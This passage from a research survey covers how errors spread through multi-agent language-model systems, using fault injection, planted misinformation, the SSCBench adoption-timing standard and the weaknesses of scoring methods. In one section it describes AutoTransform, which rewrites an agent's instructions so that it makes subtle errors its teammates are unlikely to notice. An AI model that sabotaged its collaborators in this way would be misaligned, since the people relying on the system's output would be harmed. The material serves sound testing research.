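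Cruz and Rey-Blanco advise other teams to test the full pipeline and say that agreement with an entry-point test "cannot be assumed". That is a sensible reading of their result, especially since how close the agreement was depends on which of the two graders is used.

### Predicting the whole from its parts

If developers could combine the results of isolated tests into a reliable forecast, they would need fewer live runs. The simplest way is to treat every message as either right or wrong and measure how often the receiver turns each kind into a correct answer. On Gong and colleagues' database questions, gpt-4o-mini as receiver answered correctly after 93.1% of the correct drafts and 6.5% of the wrong ones. If the upstream agent is right with probability p, the system should be right with probability

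0.931p + 0.065(1 − p)

Of the original 150 drafts, 58 were correct, so p is 58/150 and the formula gives 40%. This necessarily matches the measured accuracy because the rates come from the same data. A better drafting agent with p = 0.7 should raise the system's accuracy to about 67%, assuming the receiver handles the new agent's drafts as it handled the old ones. It may not, because a stronger agent's remaining errors may be harder to catch.

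The formula's flaw becomes clearer with more reviewers. Suppose a second reviewer with the same two rates checks the first one's answers, a third checks the second's, and so on. The formula predicts that accuracy will climb from 40% towards about 49%. But if every reviewer is the same language model with the same evidence, the others will probably get a question wrong if the first did. The formula accounts for whether an answer is right or wrong but not for how hard the question is, so it wrongly treats each review as a fresh chance to succeed.

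Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, replace the two states with a measure of how much an error changes each message. Their method is called REPA, short for Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents. It works in four steps:

1. Run the whole workflow on a question, then run it again with an error added and everything else the same.
2. At each agent, have another language model compare the two inputs and the two outputs. It scores the differences from 0 to 1 in four categories: factual errors, hallucination, faithfulness to sources, and irrelevance to the task.
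3. Use many such pairs to estimate two tables of numbers for each agent. The input-assembly map A describes how errors from the original source and from other agents combine in its input. The agent-response map M describes how the resulting change in its input alters its output.
4. To make a prediction, start with the measured error at its source and apply the maps in the order in which the agents run. Each agent's predicted output becomes part of the next agent's predicted input. If agents exchange several rounds of messages, every turn counts as a separate step.

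If f contains the changes that reach an agent from the source and from earlier agents, A is the agent's assembly map and M is its response map, then the predicted change in its input is Af and the predicted change in its output is MAf. In an invented example with one category of error, an error of 0.6 enters the drafting agent's input. That agent's response map is 0.8, so the draft changes by 0.48. The reviewing agent's assembly map gives the draft a weight of 0.9, so the reviewer's input changes by 0.432. If its response map is 0.5, its answer changes by 0.216. If the reviewer also reads the faulty source directly, with a weight of 0.3, its input changes by 0.612 and its answer by 0.306.

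Yu and colleagues tested REPA on questions they hadn't used to estimate the maps, in six kinds of workflow on three Qwen models. They measured how well it ranked the test conditions by how much an error changed the final output. REPA's average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the original error without modelling the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

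REPA was much less successful at predicting the size of the change. Its mean absolute error was between 0.22 and 0.24 across the three models, compared with 0.25 to 0.26 for direct regression. Results also varied by subject in a separate test. For questions about photosynthesis, the rank correlation was 0.82 but the average error was 0.39, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1. REPA might help a developer choose which workflow to examine first, but it couldn't reliably predict how much an error would change the final answer. A change in the answer also isn't necessarily a failure, since an output can change a good deal and still be correct.

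The comparison with direct regression probably also makes REPA look better than it is. Yu and colleagues fitted a single regression for each workflow, pooling cases where every agent received the error with cases where only one did. REPA's predictions took this difference into account. Errors shown to all the agents lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 points, while errors shown to one agent lowered it by about 2 to 4, so a separate regression for each placement would be a fairer baseline. The scoring also has a weakness, because the scoring model's prompt included information about the planted error and an instruction to ignore it. If the model didn't fully ignore it, the local and final scores could agree more than they should.

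Yu and colleagues built the maps by measuring each agent inside the running workflow, with messages from its real upstream agents. REPA therefore shows that measurements taken inside a system can help predict how errors move through it, but not that testing each agent alone with synthetic messages, whose mix may differ from the mix in use, would produce the same maps.

In a simple direct test, the developer could estimate the response maps from isolated tests, combine them in the same way, and compare the resulting prediction with live runs and with ordinary REPA's prediction. If the two predictions were equally good, isolated measurements would be enough for that workflow. If only ordinary REPA worked, the messages or the context in the isolated tests must have been wrong.

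Yu and colleagues also tried working backwards to find a faulty agent. They chose the agent whose work had deteriorated most beyond what its upstream agents could explain. This located the fault in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for choosing the agent with the largest local change. However, the fault was easy to recognise because they had disabled the first agent and made it return a placeholder instead of an answer. Finding an agent that wrote a plausible but wrong date would be harder.

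According to Yu and colleagues, Jamshidi and colleagues' *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) also introduced controlled errors, graded the intermediate results and examined the arrangement of agents, but it did not combine local measurements into a prediction for the whole system. Liu's *Contagion Networks* (2026) made such a prediction for how preferences spread among agents that evaluate other work. Yu and colleagues didn't compare REPA with either method because the methods measure different things, so there is no evidence yet about which predicts better.

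### Testing components and testing systems

The strongest reason to test the assembled system is that some failures don't come from any one agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, focuses on failures that arise when two or more agents interact. Two agents might each follow reasonable instructions but keep returning a draft to each other without settling their disagreement. Testing either agent with one fixed message would miss this failure because the test would end before the second exchange.

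However, organisations often can't assemble the whole system for testing. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems in which one organisation governs every agent from systems shared by several organisations and from open environments with no central authority. A company may be able to test its purchasing agent with its own accounting agent, but it can't make a supplier's agent available for thousands of trials. On the open internet, it may not even know which agents its own will meet. The company then has to test with recorded or synthetic messages, despite their faults, and watch what happens after release.

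Even when a full test is possible, it may reveal little about what to fix. Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that benchmarks for coding agents need results for individual components. They work at Tessl, where they built a system in which different agents divide up work, write code, review changes and test the result. A single task can take hours and end in one score, and a low score doesn't show which component caused the failure. Rerunning the system with each component removed in turn takes even longer. They compare testing individual components to ordinary software development, where programmers test small units of code as well as the integrated program.

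Their main evidence concerns the software around the model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, entries that all used Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 79.8%. Different organisations submitted the entries, so they may also have differed in settings such as how much computing the model used for each answer. Still, a spread of nearly 22 points is too large to ignore, and reporting a single score for "the model" hides it.

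This evidence supports testing the harness separately, but it also shows a danger in testing components alone. If the same model performs so differently in different harnesses, its score in a test harness may not hold in the one the company uses. Gorinova and colleagues themselves cite research suggesting that performance depends on how well the model and the harness fit together. A component that passes alone could also do worse in the full system for reasons unrelated to its inputs, as the neuroscience agents did when they had more work.

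Gold inputs give a developer some of the benefits of both kinds of test. The developer can run the full system, save each stage's output, then replace one output with a correct version and rerun only the later stages. If the final result improves, the replaced output was part of the problem. The developer should also try replacing several outputs together because, as the neuroscience experiment shows, correcting one stage may do little while others remain broken. Like any replay, this test leaves out the upstream agents' replies.

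Testing the receiver with correct messages also works better for some kinds of message than for others. The neuroscientists had trusted software that could produce the correct intermediate results, but a draft, a plan or a piece of advice may have many correct versions, and an expert's version may be clearer than anything the upstream agent would write. The receiver's score with the expert's version is then closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of its score in the whole system. A developer who wants to know how much the system would gain from a better upstream agent could test the receiver with correct messages that the upstream agent actually wrote, but would still need live runs to learn how often it writes them.

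## Faults injected into running systems

In fault injection, a tester runs the whole system and interferes with one message in transit to see how this affects the running agents. A program called an interceptor sits between two agents. The upstream agent writes its message as usual, and the interceptor delays, deletes or changes it. The agents keep running afterwards, so the receiver may notice the error, pass it on or ask for the message again. The upstream agent can answer that request, unlike the sender of a replayed message.

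Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, describe a tool for injecting faults. In their smallest example, a planner sends a plan to a coder. The tester marks that handoff in the existing code, runs the task once normally, then runs it again with a rule that drops the plan or cuts it short. The tool records both runs in the same format, so the tester can compare them step by step.

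Even matched runs are hard to compare. In ChatDev, a system of agents that design, write and test software, delaying one message by one second made a run 59 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was under 7 seconds. The delay doesn't change what any agent reads, so some of the extra time is probably ordinary variation between runs. Model outputs differ, and a few long runs can dominate an average.

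### Faulty agents and edited messages

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an early study, compared two ways of creating errors, called AutoTransform and AutoInject. With AutoTransform, a language model reads an agent's instructions, lists mistakes that the other agents would be unlikely to notice, and rewrites the instructions so that the agent still does its job but makes such mistakes. AutoInject leaves the agent unchanged and edits its messages. By default, it puts errors into 20% of the lines or sentences in every message the chosen agent sends.

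Huang and colleagues tried both methods on six multi-agent systems, with one faulty agent at a time. The tasks were programming, arithmetic with hidden traps, translation, and judging which of two answers is better. The table shows the average change in score, in points out of 100.

| Model behind the agents | AutoTransform | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −11.4 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o | −18.2 | −11.3 |

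The order reverses between the two models, but the gap on GPT-3.5 is under one point. The larger change is that AutoTransform did much more damage with GPT-4o, the better model. GPT-3.5 tended to lose track of its instruction to make mistakes, especially when other agents asked for corrections, while GPT-4o followed it. AutoInject had about the same effect on both, perhaps because GPT-3.5 wrote the planted errors in both cases. A tester who instructs an agent to fail therefore measures the model's skill at sabotage as well as the other agents' resistance to it.

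AutoInject's errors also helped more often than AutoTransform's, raising the score in ten combinations of task, system and model, compared with one. In one case, AutoInject added a bug to a Fibonacci function that already had one. The second agent complained about the added bug, and the coder fixed both. An agent instructed to make mistakes would be less likely to fix them.

In programming tasks, raising the share of faulty lines from 40% to 60% improved the results of three of the six systems. Huang and colleagues think the errors became so obvious that other agents asked for corrections. An isolated test can show whether a receiver spots an obvious error, but only a live run can show whether the sender then repairs it.

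### Messages that go missing or arrive damaged

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied faults in delivery on a much larger scale, with more than 29,000 runs. They used 100 tasks on simulated websites, in software repair and in office work. The agents ran on DeepSeek V4 Flash or one of two Qwen models, in three workflows:

- In the sequential workflow, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
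- The flat workflow has the same chain, but the worker also sends its evidence directly to the deciding agent.
- In the hierarchical workflow, a supervisor gives the task to a worker, gets the evidence back and decides.

The interceptor can act on the request for an action, on the observation that comes back from a website or tool, or on the handoff of evidence to the agent that checks it or makes the decision. Zhou and colleagues did not inject faults into the opening message, because the team might never start without it. In their fault-free runs, messages passed through the same interceptor unchanged.

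The main experiment had seven conditions: no fault, a lost request, and five faults at the evidence handoff. In those five, the evidence went missing, arrived too late, was replaced by an outdated copy, lost some of its content but remained readable, or arrived with altered content. Of the 18,900 runs, 16,200 had a scheduled fault. Of these, 318 never reached the chosen handoff, so the interceptor applied only 15,882 faults. Zhou and colleagues excluded the 318 because counting them as either surviving a fault or failing because of one would have distorted the result.

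The task failed in 80.2% of the 15,882 runs with an applied fault. Some of those tasks would have failed anyway, so a better measure includes only tasks that succeeded in the matching fault-free run. The faults made 96.5% to 97.2% of these tasks fail in the sequential and hierarchical workflows, and 36.8% to 61.6% in the flat one, depending on the model.

These rates depend on a strict definition of success. For some tasks, the final answer had to be both correct and supported by the evidence that arrived. In one run on the discussion forum, the answer matched the expected one, but the run counted as a failure because three required evidence fields were missing. Under that rule, a workflow with only one route for the evidence is almost certain to fail when the evidence disappears. Scoring only the answers would probably produce fewer failures.

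### A second route to the evidence

Across all applied faults, the flat workflow succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. The location of the fault explains most of the difference. The table shows success rates, in percent, for DeepSeek on website administration tasks when one message went missing. It includes only tasks that succeeded without a fault.

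| Workflow | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Flat | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |

On these tasks, the worker reads a page, acts, and reads again, so if it misses one observation, it may get the same information from the next. Zhou and colleagues checked 110 sequential and hierarchical runs with a lost observation. In 82 of them, the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The 28 runs without another table all failed. By the evidence handoff, the worker had stopped looking things up, so only the second copy in the flat workflow could replace lost evidence. On the forum, software and office tasks, no later step fetched the information again, and no run recovered from a lost request or observation.

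A test of the deciding agent alone could not have shown this. If a tester gives it a prompt with the evidence missing, the result is the same for all three workflows, because the test doesn't include the other agents. A tester who knew about the second copy could add it to the prompt, but the test still wouldn't show whether a worker would go back to the website. That depends on the worker's tools and on what the other agents ask for, which an isolated test leaves out.

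On 1,408 matched cases, switching to the flat workflow recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching the model recovered only 0.2% to 4.5%. Switching the model should help little when the fault removes information, because no model can use evidence it never receives. These results are weak evidence about plausible wrong messages, where the choice of receiver can matter a great deal, as it did in Gong and colleagues' experiments.

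The results of Huang and colleagues seem to conflict with this, because their hierarchical systems lost only 5.5 points, while flat ones lost 10.5 and linear ones 23.7. But the two papers use these terms differently. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchical systems, a judge or critic at the top could compare several agents' versions of the same work, whereas Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical workflow had one worker and one route. In both papers, the structure that held up best gave the final agent more than one source to draw on. Huang and colleagues' evidence is weaker because they tested only two systems of each kind, with different prompts and numbers of agents, while Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks and models through all three workflows.

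A second route helps only if the fault doesn't affect it too. In a follow-up with 18 runs per condition, Zhou and colleagues added protection that checked the evidence and fetched it again if something was wrong. When they corrupted only the first handoff, this raised the sequential workflow from 0 successes to 18. When they also corrupted the refetched evidence, it stayed at 0. The flat workflow succeeded in all 18 runs unless they corrupted its extra route too, in which case it had 0 successes.

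Both routes in the flat workflow start from the same worker, so if that worker reaches a wrong conclusion, both routes would carry it. If the drafting agent in the Birmingham example sent the 2005 date to two colleagues, neither copy would correct the other. The 53% success rate therefore applies to messages damaged in transit, and there's no reason to expect the same advantage when the sender is wrong.

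### Failures that nobody notices

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continued after the fault without an immediate rejection or stop, and then failed. They had full records for about two-thirds of all failures. Of these 8,335 failures, 20.7% were silent, though the rate depended heavily on the fault.

| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
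| Altered evidence | 26.3% |
| Outdated copy of the evidence | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost or late evidence | 0% |

The software can detect a missing message because the agent is left waiting, but a message missing three fields looks like any other unless someone has written a check for those fields. Partial evidence accounted for 69.6% of the silent failures.

Silent failures were almost as common in the flat workflow (16.6% of all runs) as in the sequential one (17.6%). The flat workflow failed much less often overall, in 32.1% of the fully recorded runs compared with about 95% for the other two workflows, so silent failures made up 51.6% of its failures. One possible reason is that the deciding agent has to rely on the other copy when a message is missing, but has no reason to when a message is only incomplete.

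A run can succeed even though an agent made the same mistake. In one set of flat runs, every run with a fault succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. A developer who looked only at the final results and later removed the extra route to save money would be surprised when runs began to fail.

Isolated tests are useful because a tester can give a verifier one message with three fields missing and see whether it accepts the evidence. Live runs also show what happens next, including which of the verifier's mistakes the rest of the system will mask.

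### Planting something that testers can trace

Zhou and colleagues tracked damage to ordinary messages. *AGENTCOLLABBENCH* (Mazumder, Roy Dipta and colleagues, 2026) instead plants something easy to recognise and follows it through the team. It has 900 tasks in software engineering, system operations and data engineering. Gemini 3 Flash drafted most of the tasks, and two human reviewers had to accept each one. The benchmark has four measures.

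| Measure | What the testers plant | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction decay rate | A rule in one agent's instructions, followed by messages from peers that invite it to break the rule | Share of the agent's turns that break the rule |
| Radioactive tracer durability | A unique code that the first agent should pass on | Deepest layer of the team where the code appears, divided by the deepest layer there is |
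| Consensus pollution rate | A false statement in one agent's context | Share of exposed responses that treat it as true |
| Cross-task leakage containment | Private codes in one task | Share of those codes that appear in the output of the next task |

If the layers run from 0 to 3 and the code last appears at layer 2, the tracer score is 2/3. A higher tracer score is better. Lower is better for the other three, including "leakage containment", which, despite its name, rises as more codes leak.

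A program finds the codes by exact matching, while a language model judges broken rules and false beliefs. The paper's main text gives 84% to 89% as the judges' agreement with human annotators, but its appendix gives those figures as the agreement between two humans. The appendix also reports 87% and 82% agreement with humans for two other model judges, but gives no figure for DeepSeek V4 Flash, the judge used for the published scores.

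Mazumder and colleagues deliberately varied the pressure to check that each measure tracks what it is meant to. For example, if the instruction decay rate measures how agents give way to their peers, stronger peer pressure should raise it. For each measure, they ran 50 tasks at each of three pressure levels, all on Llama 3.1 8B.

| What they increased | Measure | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
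| Peer pressure | Rules broken | 6.8% | 9.7% | 13.9% |
| Plausibility of the false statement | Responses that accept it | 40.1% | 59.5% | 81.1% |
| Intensity of the planted leak | Private codes leaked | 7.2% | 11.0% | 26.1% |
| Separation between agents | Tracer score | 72.7% | 60.5% | 36.0% |

All four moved in the expected direction, although the confidence interval for the leakage trend includes zero. This is reasonable evidence that the measures respond to the right things, at least in one small model. It doesn't show that a bad score predicts failure at the task, which Mazumder and colleagues leave to future work. The result in the second row is also consistent with Cho and colleagues' finding that plausible errors are more persuasive.

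The main experiment compared four models, with these average scores in percent:

| Model | Rules broken | False statement accepted | Tracer score | Private codes leaked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 4.1 mini | 3.4 | 17.7 | 80.3 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 1.5 | 22.0 | 84.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B | 0.9 | 20.7 | 94.0 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1 | 40.3 | 62.6 | 4.9 |

No model came first on every measure, and Mazumder and colleagues conclude that each has its own profile. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks in the table, because none of the differences in leakage is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and only Llama differs clearly from the rest on false statements.

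Team structure accounted for 7% to 40% of the variation in the tracer score, depending on the model. GPT 4.1 mini scored 100% when every agent could write to every other, 76% in a chain, and 49% when several branches converged on one agent. The 100% score is partly due to the setup, because a code sent directly to everyone doesn't have to be forwarded. When the sender's message contained a code, the next GPT 4.1 mini agent dropped it 16% of the time in a chain and 33% of the time in a converging team. The other three models showed the same pattern.

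Mazumder and colleagues traced 90 cases in which a code didn't reach the end of a converging team. In 47 of them, the code reached the agent that merged the branches, but that agent dropped it. In one case, an upstream agent had labelled as a "Critical Security Constraint" the rule that all container images had to come from an approved private registry. The merging agent combined two inputs into a complete deployment file but left out the rule. A test that gave the agent only the message containing the rule might have missed this failure, because the agent would have had nothing else to attend to. Replaying both inputs together would be a fairer test.

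The comparison between structures has two weaknesses. Mazumder and colleagues wrote each task for one structure, so the tasks differ as well as the structures. Exact matching can also count a rule as lost when an agent obeys it without repeating the rule's code, although in the registry example the rule itself was gone.

### False information among honest agents

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave some agents a false passage as extra information and let a team of three debate a question for up to five turns. They didn't edit any messages or instruct any agent to deceive. Each receiver therefore read a real message from another agent, although the researchers had planted the mistake behind it. The questions tested common sense, moral judgement and factual knowledge, and the agents ran on Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash or GPT-OSS-120B.

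The researchers' most useful step was the baseline. They asked the same model the same question three separate times, included the false passage in as many of those runs as there were debaters who received it, and took a majority vote. The vote serves as a prediction of the team's answer based on agents tested alone. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the debate's shows how much the interaction changed the result.

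With no false passage, the separate vote was a good forecast of the debate's result, and the two did not differ significantly in 16 of 18 comparisons. With one misinformed agent out of three, debate was never significantly better than the vote. On moral questions it was worse, by 7 to 12 percentage points when the debate also ended in a vote. The other two agents would have outvoted the misinformed one, but it sometimes persuaded them during discussion. With two or three misinformed agents, the forecast was usually too low. GLM and GPT-OSS did up to 24 points better in debate than in the separate vote, and up to 29 points better when the last speaker's answer decided the outcome. Llama was less consistent, and did 7 points worse in debate on the common-sense questions.

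A developer who tested only single agents would therefore have been right about the clean team but wrong about the misinformed ones, and the direction of the error would have depended on how many agents had read the passage. The errors might have differed in size with other passages, because Becker and colleagues used only those that two judge models had confirmed as misleading. On questions with two possible answers, the confirmed passages harmed a single agent three to seven times as much as the other passages did.

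In the debates, a misinformed agent disagreed with its peers much more often than an uninformed one did, but its peers were no more likely to adopt its answer in any one disagreement. Its position in the speaking order mattered more. Others adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first. A tester who shows a receiver one fixed transcript has already determined how often the peers disagree and who speaks last.

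Timing also affected the remedies. When all three agents had read the false passage, adding a sentence to the prompt warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy under voting by up to 18 points. The warning did not significantly reduce accuracy when the passage was true. A verifier that listed unsupported claims after the agents had stated their answers, but before the vote, changed between 2% and 25% of final answers and never raised accuracy. Testing the verifier alone could have shown whether it found unsupported claims, but not that it would find them too late to help.

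### What the experimenter still chooses

In all of these experiments, the agents' reactions are real, but the experimenters chose what goes wrong, where and how often. The location of the faults can account for most of a result. In the main experiment by Zhou and colleagues, five of the six faults hit the evidence handoff, and the flat workflow led the sequential one by about 50 points. They also compared the two workflows on a different set of five faults, only two of which hit that handoff. Averaging those five with equal weight gives a lead of about 22 points. For faults that hit only requests and observations, the lead is under one point. To estimate how much a second route would help, developers need to know where messages go missing in their own systems.

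The type of fault can also be unrealistic. In a separate set of 3,780 runs, Zhou and colleagues introduced faults in the network itself and recorded what the agents received. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted content in these runs, so the altered evidence in the main experiment would have to come from somewhere else, such as a bug in the software that assembles the messages. Delays were more realistic, since a fixed network delay reached the agents as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in the rest.

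Frequency is the hardest of the three to get right. Zhou and colleagues scheduled a fault in every run outside the control condition, so the 80.2% is the failure rate when a fault has occurred. If such faults affected one run in a thousand, they would cause at most about eight failures in 10,000 runs. Becker and colleagues also chose whether one, two or three agents would read a false passage, and AutoInject alters every message from the faulty agent unless the tester lowers the rate.

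A developer can correct this for lost and late messages by counting missing deliveries and timeouts in the system's logs, then weighting each fault by how often it occurs. But the faults that were most often silent leave no log entry, and neither does a well-written draft with the wrong date, so somebody has to read the messages from ordinary runs to find out how common those are.

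## What an injected error proves

When a tester plants a false statement and an agent repeats it, the error has spread. Whether the agent is also unreliable depends on what it could have known. Suppose a booking system reports that it has changed a flight, but a tester has secretly blocked the change. An agent that tells the customer the flight was changed has made a reasonable inference. If the agent had just read the unchanged booking, telling the customer this would be a serious mistake.

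*SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for telling these cases apart. The agents handle requests for a simulated shop and a simulated airline, and all the faults are in what the agents' tools return.

### Evidence against a fault

In SSCBench, a fault makes a tool return a false statement about some fact while an authoritative record still shows the correct information. The agent uses the fact when one of its messages, tool calls or handoffs depends on it. It adopts the fault if it treats the false statement as true in any of these uses. Looking up the fact to check it doesn't count as adoption.

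An observation is valid counterevidence only if it meets five conditions. In the flight example, they work like this:

- Authority: the source is at least as authoritative as the one that carried the false statement. The stored reservation qualifies.
- Entity: the observation is about the same reservation.
- Scope: it shows the reservation after the blocked change, and nothing else has altered the same details since.
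- Independence: the tester hasn't altered it to agree with the false statement.
- Sufficiency: together with what the agent already knows about the task and its tools, it contradicts the false statement.

The sufficiency condition excludes much information that is merely related. For example, a shop's product record lists every valid version of an item, but the agent can't use it to refute a false entry in an order without knowing which version the order refers to.

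Three times then matter. T_F is when the false statement reaches the agent, T_E is when the agent has seen all the counterevidence it needs, and T_S is when it first uses the affected fact after the fault. The order of T_E and T_S gives three conditions:

| Condition | Order | What the agent had seen at first use |
|---|---|---|
| Pre | T_E before T_S | Enough to refute the false statement |
| Late | T_E after T_S | Not enough, though it saw the rest later |
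| Absent | No T_E | Not enough, then or later |

Here are two runs of the flight example:

| Order | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool reports success (T_F) | The tool reports success (T_F) |
| 2 | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed (T_S) | The agent reads the unchanged reservation (T_E) |
| 3 | The agent reads the unchanged reservation (T_E) | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed (T_S) |

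Both runs contain the same false claim, so they count equally in a simple count of adoptions. But only the agent in run B contradicted evidence it had already seen, while the agent in run A trusted its tool and checked too late.

He and colleagues included a fault only after finding a series of ordinary steps that would reveal the truth before the first use. They tested a model with the fault only if it had already completed the task without it. "Absent" therefore means that evidence was available but the agent didn't find it.

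### What 1,191 runs showed

The benchmark has 120 faults of four kinds. One kind is a false report of a flight change, and the others alter a return date, a payment type or the version of an item in an order. Five models from three companies produced 1,191 runs with injected faults. He et al. base their main figures on the first run of each case.

For the blocked flight changes, they could establish the order of events in 141 of these runs. The agents adopted the fault in 101. In 57 of those, no counterevidence ever appeared. In the other 44 it did, but it came before the first use in only 17 and after it in 27. The percentages for each model also allow a count of how many runs could have supported each claim:

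| Claim | Runs that could show it | Runs that did |
|---|---|---|
| The agent adopted the fault | 141 | 101 (72%) |
| The agent adopted the fault and saw counterevidence at some point | 84 | 44 (52%) |
| The agent adopted the fault after seeing counterevidence | 57 | 17 (30%) |

Agents adopted the injected error in all 84 runs that lacked timely evidence. A tester who reported the 72% as the rate at which agents ignore evidence would be reporting more than twice the true rate.

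The 30% also summarizes the five models poorly. At least 13 of the 17 runs came from deepseek-flash, which had timely evidence in 25 runs. gpt-5.6-luna had it in all 29 of its runs and adopted the fault once. The other three models had timely evidence in only three runs combined, none of them from deepseek-v4-pro, so the test shows almost nothing about how these three treat such evidence.

Leaving out runs where the evidence came late or not at all would let an agent escape criticism by never checking. An agent that confirms an important change without rereading the reservation may well be too trusting, but that is a different weakness from ignoring evidence and needs a different remedy. When He et al. removed a cue that had led agents to reread the reservation, the number of runs with timely evidence fell from 54 of 115 to none, and the number in which the agent adopted the false statement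 rose from 76 to 115. A prompt to check could therefore help agents that don't look, but would do less for one that looks and still repeats the false statement.

The altered return dates give clearer evidence of that second weakness. The tool gave the agents the outbound flight along with a return date that made no sense for a round trip, so they had evidence against the false date from the start, but they adopted it in all 149 runs. However, they had to notice the conflict themselves, which is harder than reading a record that directly contradicts a claim.

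Checking only an agent's final position can also miss an earlier error. In the flight runs with late evidence, 26 of 27 agents no longer endorsed the false claim at the end, compared with 3 of the 17 that had adopted it despite timely evidence. Most of the agents given late evidence had corrected themselves, but only after giving the customer false information or acting on it. He and colleagues therefore distinguish between preventing an error, revising it and repairing its effects.

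Their timings depend on judgments about what each agent had used and when. Three people reviewed 120 runs to check the automatic labels, and a fourth settled disagreements. The labels matched the final human verdict on adoption in 111 of 120 runs and on the timing condition in 66 of 70. The comparison between conditions is descriptive, since runs in which an agent checks early may differ in other ways. The rates apply to two simulated businesses.

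### The same standard for another agent's message

SSCBench's standard can be adapted to messages between agents, although the benchmark doesn't inject faults into them. In the Birmingham example, the false statement is the drafting agent's date, and the passage on the 2010 cup win refutes it. If the prompt contains that passage, the reviewing agent has timely evidence. If the agent has to search for the passage, it might find the evidence only after answering, or never.

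A message from another agent is usually weaker counterevidence than a document. He et al. don't count an agent's own assertions at all. If a third agent writes that Birmingham last won in 2010, the reviewing agent has two conflicting claims but no refutation. If the third agent instead pastes in the passage itself, the text comes from a good source, but through an agent that could have misquoted it. A tester should decide before the runs whether such a quotation counts.

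Independence is also harder to guarantee. If the agent that wrote the draft chose the documents too, it may have left out the cup win for the same reason that it got the date wrong. The scope condition matters for messages about work in progress. "All the tests pass" may be true when a coding agent writes it and false after the next edit, so a later failure doesn't show that the message was wrong.

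In a longer chain, each agent needs its own T_E and T_S. The reviewing agent may see the cup result and still approve the wrong date, while the agent that publishes the answer sees only the approval. Recording only that counterevidence "was available in the system" would assign both agents equal blame.

Some of the earlier experiments meet this standard. The receivers in Gong and colleagues' study had the relevant evidence when they gave up correct answers, as did those that Shehata and Li gave log entries. Qu and colleagues' prompts contained nothing that refuted the scripted peers, so those trials show that receivers adopted what the peers said, but not that they ignored evidence.

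The standard also shows a limit of isolated tests. When a tester puts the documents and the message in a single prompt, the timing is fixed at "pre". A receiver that runs its own searches in actual use will produce a mixture of all three conditions. In the flight results, a test with only timely evidence would have found 30% adoption, while the actual mixture gave 72%.

### How scoring can hide the effect

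Scoring can also make an injected error seem harmless. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) re-scored recorded runs from agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. In the injection test, the software intercepted an agent's first tool call and replaced one detail with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent received the result for Manchester and continued.

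Gurram compared 1,085 pairs of runs, each with the same model and task, with and without the injected error. Three scoring methods gave very different results:

| Scoring method | Wrong without injection | Wrong with injection | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic check | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
| Panel of three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| Text matching | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

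The deterministic check is a program that recomputes the correct tool results, then checks which tools the agent called, with what details, what changed as a result, and whether the values in the answer are right. The model judges were given only the answer and a stored reference text, which described the task, as in "Weather analysis for Mumbai", without giving the correct weather. An answer with the wrong temperature fits that description as well as one with the right temperature. The judges also marked about two-thirds of answers wrong in both conditions, so their verdicts reflected few of the changes that the injection caused. The text matching even made the injected error look helpful, since an answer about the wrong city can still share words with the reference.

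More human reviewers wouldn't have solved the problem. Three people labelled 100 runs and agreed closely with one another, but they used the same vague references. The reviewers disagreed with the deterministic check on 18 runs. The correct tool results supported the check in 16 of these and the reviewers in none, though only one person judged the disagreements.

A model can also look robust because the error never reaches it. Gemini-2.0-Flash called no tools in 165 of its 175 injection runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. It was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the injection. Gurram's earlier analysis had described the model as rejecting 95% of injected errors.

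Gurram's paper is a single-author preprint, and this version replaces the measurements in the first two. Gurram withdrew several earlier claims, including an estimate that errors spread with a probability of about 0.62. All the main runs used one harness, which didn't tell the models what format the tools expected. Supplying the formats raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy without injection from 28.2% to 54.5%. The 22-point figure is therefore unlikely to hold for other agents. The contrast between the scoring methods is more reliable because all three scored the same runs, although Gurram developed the deterministic check while looking at some of the same data.

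Model judges can also make the opposite mistake. He and colleagues gave a judge a full description of each fault and what would refute it. Among the runs it gave a verdict on, the agent had received a false statement without adopting it in 20, and the judge wrongly reported adoption in 16 of those. It made the same mistake in 5 of 32 runs without a fault. The judge seems to have confused the presence of a fault with the agent's use of it. A tester who checked the judge only on runs without a fault would have missed most of these errors.

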